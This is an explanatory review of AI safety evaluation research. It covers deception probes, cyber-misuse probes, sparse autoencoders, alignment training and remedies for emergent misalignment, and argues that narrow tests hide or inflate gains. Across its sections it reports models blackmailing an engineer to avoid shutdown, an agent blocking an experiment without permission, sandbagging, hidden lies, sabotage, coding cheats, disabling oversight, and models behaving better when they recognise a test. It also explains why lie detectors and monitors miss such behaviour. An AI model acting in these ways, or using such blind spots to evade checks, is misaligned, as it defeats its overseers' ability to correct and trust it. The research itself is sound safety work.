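Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more ambitious deception probe in 2025. Apollo trained it on pairs of simple factual statements, one with a prompt that encouraged honesty and one with a prompt that encouraged deception. The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not set the threshold as described. The code used individual token scores from all the calibration answers,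 whereas the described method first averages the scores within each answer. With the described method, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction changed only the threshold, so the problem would not have shown up in the AUROC.

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on models they had trained to hide something. For example, one model assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table shows how three of the detectors did on these models and on the same base models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

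| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe had become useless as measured by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC was as good as the second probe's, meaning it ranked lies above honest answers equally well. Much of the difference between the two probes therefore came from their thresholds, though both had also lost information. The third detector, which uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, lost more of it.

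The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It did well partly because the researchers kept only test cases in which the reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief.

Training a model to lie was not the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was already 0.5. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so the training more plausibly caused its later decline.

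These retests can also make probes look worse than they are. A model that has only learned to recite a false statement is not lying unless it believes otherwise, so a lie detector is correct not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models built for such research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They tried to avoid this problem in their own models by checking the models' written reasoning. In an earlier benchmark of lies told under pressure, an automated check disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies.

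Contrived data can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. If a model lies because its prompt told it to, a probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removes such clues from tests of bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and finds that AUROC falls by 8 to 38 points. A detector can also learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of whether the model was sandbagging. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that read the text of answers rather than activations. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but 2% when all the answers came from one model.

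Evidence is mixed on whether better training data would solve these problems. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied examples, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with changes for individual models ranging from a gain of 0.08 to a loss of 0.13. More encouragingly, *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that its probes for false statements kept improving on SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by AI agents, as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 examples. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did.

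Researchers still set up the sabotage in such a test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to a model that deceives strategically for its own ends, but argues that researchers currently have no way to test whether they do. It says researchers would need evidence of this before responding to a probe's alarm with a disruptive step, such as pausing a deployment.

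## Probe improvements that appear only on varied data

A narrow test can also make a good probe look no better than a poor one. For example, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured nine error rates and kept several kinds of input out of the training data.

| Test inputs | Error measured | Kind of input in training data | Kind of input used to set the threshold |
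|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | False alarms | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | False alarms | Yes | No |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False alarms | Yes | No |
| Long ordinary coding requests | False alarms | No | No |
| Short attacks | Misses | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Misses | No | No |
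| Known jailbreaks | Misses | No | No |
| Attacks that a language model had rewritten | Misses | No | No |

Even the familiar kinds of input differed somewhat between training and testing. For example, the ordinary requests came from one Google product in training and another in testing. Each long attack combined a harmful request with the contents of several code repositories. Kramár and colleagues discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks they had made because the harmful requests in them also appeared in the short training data.

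### How the probes combine tokens

A probe has a list of activations for each of a prompt's n tokens and has to turn them all into one score. The simplest design multiplies each token's activations xⱼ by a fixed set of weights w and takes the mean:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

A short harmful passage in a long prompt then hardly affects the result. An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens matter. It passes each xⱼ through a small neural network to get yⱼ, and then computes a weighted average:

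score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Here qₕ determines how much weight a token gets, and vₕ determines how harmful it looks. The outer sum runs over several "heads", which are copies of the calculation with different learned values.

Giving harmful tokens more weight works on short prompts but can still fail on very long ones. Suppose a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens and the probe gives each of them 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. The harmful tokens would have over 99% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, but less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

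The rolling-window probe computes the weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. With αⱼ as a token's attention weight and vⱼ as its harmfulness value, each head has

score = maxₜ [ Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t.

Ten harmful tokens in a row now produce the same average no matter how much text surrounds them. A related design, MultiMax, takes each head's highest single-token value and adds these up: Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

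Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more windows that could cross the threshold. If every harmless window independently had a one in ten million chance of crossing it, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause one 8.6% of the time.

### What the long prompts revealed

The table gives error rates in percent for six of the probes and for two Gemini models that read the prompt and judged it directly.

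| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary requests flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 47.56 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 43.39 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 42.46 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 35.50 |
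| Attention training, MultiMax scoring | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 | 2.70 | 3.94 |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 38.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37 | 55.41 | 0.2 | 27.41 | 41.76 |

The study's test set lists 918 short attacks, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the 1.4-point gap between the attention and rolling-window probes. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take about 6,800 attacks per probe, by the usual formula for separate samples. On long attacks the gap is 85 points, and a handful of attacks would be enough to notice it.

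A developer who tested only on short prompts might even have chosen the attention probe, the worse of the two. On those prompts, the rolling-window probe missed fewer attacks (by 1.40 percentage points) and flagged fewer harmless security questions (6.71% compared with 10.07%), but it flagged more ordinary requests (0.7% compared with 0.3%). Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on security questions 2. With these weights, the rolling-window probe gains 5 × 1.40 + 2 × 3.36 = 13.7 on attacks and security questions but loses 50 × 0.4 = 20 on ordinary requests, so the attention probe scores better.

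The attention probe also did slightly better on a collection of public datasets where the training and test items came from the same source, with a median AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.979 for the rolling-window design.

The improvement is mostly confined to long prompts. The rolling-window probe's miss rate on multi-turn attacks was about ten percentage points lower than the other probe's, but it did no better on known jailbreaks (both probes missed 2.4%) and hardly any better on rewritten attacks.

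Part of the 85-point gap may come from the threshold. The attention probe flagged none of the long ordinary requests, which suggests it scored all long prompts low, harmful or not. Its two error rates are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.12 to 1, whereas the rolling-window probe's must be at least 0.95. If the attention probe still ranked long attacks above long ordinary requests, a lower threshold for long inputs would close much of the gap. Kramár and colleagues used one threshold for all lengths and chose it using short prompts, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

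Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem. The probe then missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The new design's main advantage was therefore its lower training cost.

The two MultiMax rows show why a test set with long attacks also needs long harmless prompts. Both probes caught every long attack, but one flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts and the other 82%. The first also missed very few multi-turn and rewritten attacks, but it flagged 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations. If tested only on attacks, it would look like the best detector in the table.

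The rolling-window probe's advantage over the attention probe isn't explained by random variation in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times with different random seeds and kept the version that did best on the validation data. When they resampled these runs, the rolling-window probe had a lower overall error than the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. Its error was indistinguishable from that of a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search.

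The lack of long prompts in the validation data was another handicap. For several designs, the seed that did best on the test data was much better than the one the researchers had chosen. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led to better choices. A narrow validation set can apparently lead researchers to pass over a good probe before the final test.

### A ranking that depends on the weights

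To rank the detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined the nine error rates into one weighted figure. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 2.04%, the rolling-window probe sixth with 2.64% and the attention probe ninth with 3.53%. (The published rates and weights don't reproduce these figures, so they are more useful as a ranking than as error rates.)

Kramár and colleagues first gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, and with thresholds chosen to suit them, the attention probe ranks third even though it misses 92% of long attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drops to eighth. Changing the weights was sensible, and they published both sets of results, but they chose the main ranking's weights after seeing how many attacks the probes missed.

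This evidence covers only one kind of misuse, and the long prompts are synthetic. Real attackers might spread a request across many files, which would be harder for a ten-token window to catch. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) comes closer to that case. Its probes track long sessions of AI agents and learn from labels on separate chunks of each session.

### Deception probes matched to the kind of deception

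The relevant differences between kinds of deception are less obvious than differences in length. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 versions of Apollo's deception probe on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest system prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the set of facts for only 2.5%. Adding more varied facts would therefore have done little to improve these probes.

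They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When they used the best type-specific probe for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the original probe.

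The smaller gain is the fairer estimate of what a developer could expect from one probe, although three of the ten datasets also supplied the validation examples. The larger gain is inflated because the best probe was chosen using the test results. If 16 probes were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent random error of 0.03, picking the highest would add about 0.05 by chance. These probes' errors are correlated, so the actual inflation is probably smaller.

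Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks on this. In the first, they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But choosing it still required labelled examples from the same dataset.

In the second check, they chose the probe in advance. They used new wording to prompt the model to commit each type of deception, then compared the matching probe with the original. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best type-specific probes in only eight. Many probes did well on certain types, such as evasion and forgery, whether or not they matched the type. This suggests that the probes respond partly to a general signal of deceptive intent. Someone who knows which type of deception to expect can probably gain more than 0.032, but these results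 don't establish that they would gain 0.108.

The choice of dataset matters at least as much as the choice of probe. On a game in which the model has to convince someone of a lie, matching raised AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.985, because there was almost no room for improvement. On questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knows the answer but faces pressure to lie, matching raised it from 0.374 to 0.697. Testing only on the game would have hidden the benefit of matching, while testing only on the MASK questions would have exaggerated it. Even 0.697 is too low for a useful monitor. Probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained far more information than the general probes used.

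*Telling FIBS* tests whether more varied training data improves probes by holding the number of training examples fixed and drawing them from between 1 and 28 families of scenarios. Across 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B, more families gave a clear gain in only 16 of 108 comparisons. The improvement that the paper reports from larger training sets therefore seems to come more from quantity than from variety.

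Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried discarding part of the activations instead. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. They kept the activations' top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most, then looked for a small subset of these on which a probe would transfer well.

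| How they chose the components | Insider trading, report to a manager | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Search using labelled test-domain examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is an upper bound because its search used labelled examples from the dataset it was meant to predict. The method in the middle row needed no labelled examples from that dataset. A language model described what each component seemed to represent in the training data and rated how well it would generalise, and the researchers kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

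The third dataset, a follow-up question about the insider trading, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 on it. A test on that dataset alone would have missed the benefit. Yoo and Skapars used one small model and one training dataset, and two of their three tests concern the same insider-trading scenario, so it's too early to say how often their method works.

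### The disputed advantage of sparse autoencoders

The longest-running argument about whether narrow test sets hide an improvement in probes concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. These entries are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as question marks or mentions of a living room. Researchers can build a probe that uses only a few features instead of all the activations.

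Such a probe discards information, so nobody expected it to do better on data like its training data. Supporters hoped it would do better on other kinds of data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer accidental patterns to learn. If they are right, testing only on data like the training data will hide the benefit.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) makes this argument against earlier negative results, which it describes as mostly coming from tests with "minimal distribution shift". This criticism is fair for some work. Even a favourable paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), leaves robustness to a change of domain for future research. But the criticism doesn't fit the two best-known negative studies very well.

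Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this hope in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful intent. The training data came from HarmBench and Alpaca, with four jailbreaks added to harmful prompts and two kinds of instruction that made harmful text innocuous. The shifted test used AdvBench, an over-refusal set and internal chat data, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions unseen in training.

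An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes with about 20 sparse features also fitted the familiar data, but did clearly worse on the shifted data. The researchers then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations to measure how much useful information it had lost. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the shifted data. The shifted data revealed a difference that an ordinary test would have hidden, but in the opposite direction from the one supporters expected.

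This test could not have shown a benefit, however, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.999, leaving the sparse one no room to do better. The near-perfect score is also surprising given that Wang and colleagues found that the performance of narrowly trained probes collapsed. Smith and colleagues trained on more varied prompts and cleaned them first, which probably explains part of the difference. At one stage, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have separated the two classes by detecting question marks.

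They found this flaw by inspecting the sparse features, then removed it for every probe. They note that this made the comparison harder for the sparse probes, since the ordinary probe might otherwise have learned the shortcut. The autoencoder was useful for finding a flaw in the dataset, even though it made a worse detector.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse probes with other methods on 113 datasets, most of them unrelated to safety. To avoid picking winners after the fact, they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then measured how adding sparse probes to the options changed the test results. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result was slightly worse. Adding sparse probes didn't help when data was scarce or unbalanced either.

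Eight of the datasets had shifted test sets, for instance with translated text or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary logistic regression generally transferred better on these. Even a feature that is easy to describe may respond to less than its description suggests. One feature that detected "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

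Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that an unequal comparison can exaggerate the advantage of sparse probes. When the sparse probe could use every token and the ordinary probe only the last one, the sparse probe won on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When the ordinary methods included an attention probe that also read every token, this fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had come from the weaker baseline.

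Goodfire has the most realistic test data. It built probes to find names, addresses and other personal details in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the probes were trained on synthetic messages, but the test included real customer messages in English and Japanese. Sparse probes found more personal details than ordinary and attention probes did, and the difference was larger on real messages than on synthetic ones, so a test on synthetic messages alone would have understated the benefit of sparse probes.

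The cause is less clear. The autoencoder was trained on Japanese as well as English web text, so it may have supplied knowledge of Japanese that the small synthetic training set lacked. In a separate comparison on synthetic data, the sparse probes had no advantage in English alone, which fits that explanation. Unlike the earlier tasks, this one also required labelling individual tokens instead of whole prompts. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the sparse probe on one measure and beat it on the other.

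Goodfire is an interpretability company reporting on its own technology, and outsiders can't easily repeat its test because it used private customer messages. Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and published a large set of them, so its negative result went against its own interest and is more credible. But Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both negative studies, so the two aren't fully independent.

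Two other studies suggest that whether sparse probes generalize better than ordinary ones depends on the data. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested shifts from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In two of four cases, sparse probes did worse on the shifted data than simple last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked inside a model for signs of whether a question is answerable. Both kinds of probe transferred well to some datasets and badly to others. For example, the ordinary probe did poorly on questions about celebrities, while a few sparse features did fairly well. A researcher who tests only one change of data could therefore find evidence in favor of either kind of probe.

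The evidence therefore supports an advantage in Goodfire's application, but not a general one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed on new combinations of familiar concepts, which is a reason to doubt that either method is the final answer. When a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, several combinations of concepts can produce the same activations, and a linear probe may be unable to separate them.

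In a 2025 exchange with the DeepMind team, interpretability researcher Sam Marks raised a different objection: even with a perfect autoencoder, probes that use only a few features might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. He said the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of concepts, and he found the conceptual arguments for expecting this fairly weak. He thought a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the probe may use. The DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that they had lost confidence because of several other failed applications as well as this one.

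There is a little evidence on Marks's proposal. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best one. This raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, but the third seemed to need all eight features. Yoo and Skapars got their larger gain on insider trading by applying a similar idea to principal components instead of an autoencoder's features.

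## Alignment training tested at increasing distance from its training data

Developers use alignment training to change how a model behaves in general, but they can train it on only a small sample of the situations it will meet. If they test it on more situations of the same kind, they can't tell from a good score whether it will behave as well in different ones. Rewording a request moves the test slightly away from the training data. Changing the whole situation, for instance from advising a user in a chat to handling a company's email, moves it much further.

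In these studies, researchers train a model on one kind of situation, then measure its behaviour on new examples of that kind, on somewhat different situations and on very different ones. At each distance, they compare it with a model that did not have the training. For example, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains on 125 principles, then tests on 16 unseen principles from the same collections, and finally on principles and prompts about finance and medicine.

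Distance from the training data is usually a matter of judgement, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures it. Before fine-tuning models on harmful examples, the researchers averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and calculated how far each test prompt's activations were from that average. In all twelve settings, the farther away a test prompt was, the less often it led to bad behaviour after fine-tuning. If the effects of alignment training weaken with distance in the same way, a test close to the training data will overstate the training's benefit.

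### Training on honeypots and training on advice

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models in a fictional workplace sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The main test averaged results from three honeypots, scenarios in which the model could reach its goal unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Anthropic pretrained the model before publishing these scenarios, so the model could not have learned them from public discussion.

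The researchers began with about 10,000 synthetic scenarios that, much like the test, gave the assistant a chance to act unethically, and kept only the responses in which it did not. Training on these helped surprisingly little. The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and act transparently, and deleted the instruction before training. In these new responses, the assistant explained why it would not act unethically.

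In a third, quite different dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the assistant has no tools to misuse and nothing of its own at stake. Claude wrote the responses and then rewrote them to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
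| Similar scenarios, bait refused | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, bait refused with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

The larger scenario set and the advice set look equally good on the honeypots alone. Anthropic also ran an older version of its automated alignment assessment, which covers a much broader range of misbehaviour. Training on the scenarios did not reduce misalignment by a corresponding amount on this assessment, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues show this comparison in a chart but give no rates in the text, so it's hard to say how large the difference was.

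They call it risky to train on the same kind of scenario as the test, because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The fall in honeypot failures is real, but it is a false gain if developers claim that the model has become safer overall.

The last row of the table shows that the advice data barely helped without the final rewriting, so unfamiliar training prompts did not produce the improvement by themselves. The quality of the responses mattered most. Because the advice is so different from the honeypots, the model can't have passed the test by imitating near-copies of it.

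Anthropic's released models fit this account. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic scenarios but did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on them. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

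Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original misalignment tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues later tested it in a new scenario, where an AI agent objects to an experiment its employer has decided to run (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). It blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario to provoke Opus 4.5 in particular, and openly blocking an experiment is much milder than blackmail. The result shows that the 0% does not extend to every kind of overreach. It can't show whether the training helped in the new scenario, because that would require testing a version of the model without that training.

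Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out responses and learns from the scores they receive. The original training conversations covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt. For the varied version, the researchers kept the user requests and added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Its honeypot scores nevertheless improved faster during training. The researchers call the improvement substantial in the post's introduction and "small but significant" in the results section, which is the safer description. Because the system prompts and tools changed together, the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed.

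Variety in the target can matter as well as variety in the training data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement achieved,

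(score − original score) / (1 − original score),

and the agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore can't win by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, which played no part in that choice, provide less biased evidence. In those conversations, the chosen methods reduced the problem in almost every comparison.

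### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Alignment training can also start before a model has learned to act as an assistant. Language models are trained on many texts about AIs that deceive or rebel, and may learn to predict that an AI will behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

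Each test question described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers had written thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for another 1,503 based on textbooks.

| Documents added | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |
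| AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |

The benefit of the good documents carried over fully to the textbook questions, while the small harm from the bad ones did not. But the textbook questions closely resemble the article questions, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-option format and about the same kinds of risk. The benefit also remained after a round of assistant training. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the one trained without them.

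OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) uses the same documents but tests models much farther from that training data. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that produces an assistant. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They midtrained one on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about AIs behaving badly. The third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

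| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Article questions | Good documents did best, bad documents worst |
| Textbook questions | A smaller difference |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad documents gave similar results on five |
| Agent tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating at coding | No significant difference on average |

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. OpenAI found smaller differences on the questions, but all three of its models scored much higher than those of Tice and colleagues, so they had less room to improve. The positive result seems to come from testing close to the training documents, and the negative one from testing farther from them, on a model that had far more training afterward.

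The version trained on bad documents was an essential control. On every chat test, training on either kind of document gave scores at least as high as training on neither. If OpenAI had compared only good documents with none, it could have concluded that training on descriptions of good behaviour improves behaviour in chat. Since bad documents did about as well, the cause may be that both versions were trained on a lot of text about alignment. The comparison also depended on the chat test, as good documents led to better results than bad ones on a blackmail scenario but worse results on a benchmark about concern for human well-being.

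*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines when midtraining works. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by cost. They trained a version of the open model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheap one. In tests where fairness and cost conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheap crew over the fair one reduced that rate to 13%.

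Ordinary chat questions did not reveal this change. Both versions could describe the charter, and both said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. A test that only asked the model about its values would therefore have shown a false gain, because the model kept stating those values after it had stopped acting on them.

In another experiment from the same study, the practice examples clearly demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules and left out the other two. Models did as well as they could on the five demonstrated rules with or without the midtraining, so a test of only those rules would have shown no benefit from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time with midtraining and 26% without it. This benefit is real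 but unreliable, and it shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents. They trained most versions only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

### Remedies that fail near the harmful data

So far, good behaviour has been strongest on inputs similar to the training data. When the training data is harmful, the danger is also greatest on similar inputs, so a test that uses very different inputs can make a model look safer than it is.

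Researchers discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies: mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the harmful examples that makes the behaviour seem expected, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

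The researchers asked the models the usual open-ended questions, then repeated them with a cue that resembled the harmful training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as code. For a model trained on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish, the cue was a reference to the sea. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Harmful data and remedy | Model | Usual questions | With a cue |
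|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code as 20% of a mix | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code as 20% of a mix | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Poisonous fish recipes as 20% of a mix | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing leaves a serious problem that barely shows up on the usual questions. Training on harmless examples afterwards worked far better, leaving only 0.41% of answers misaligned. But that remainder would be easy to miss, because even a tester who knew the right cue would see no misaligned answers about two times in three if they collected only 100 independent answers.

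Inoculation had mixed results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the test included that instruction, 21.6% of answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. With the same kind of cue, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when trained with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

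Few developers would reuse such an instruction in a product, so these rates may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Harmless prompts can also act as cues, which is more worrying. Some GPT-4.1 models inoculated during training on insecure code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt merely asked for honesty. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

The remedies still do some good, because they usually reduce misbehaviour with the cue as well as without it. In one exception, though, GPT-4.1 learned to identify itself as Hitler when a question had a certain format, and did so 31% of the time. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most training runs, but when the training instruction was restored, the model identified itself as Hitler almost every time.

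Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar hidden change. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself normally when asked who it was, unless told to answer in a code format. They also found that preventive training on correct financial or medical advice, given before harmful training, made GPT-4.1 less willing to disable oversight but also less truthful. Reporting only one of these measures would give the wrong impression of its effect.

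The difference between chat and agent tasks can act as a cue too. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to cheat in training and become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when a test is far from the training data in topic and format, both can still look like tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises an evaluation, safety training may improve its score by making it better at recognising evaluations.

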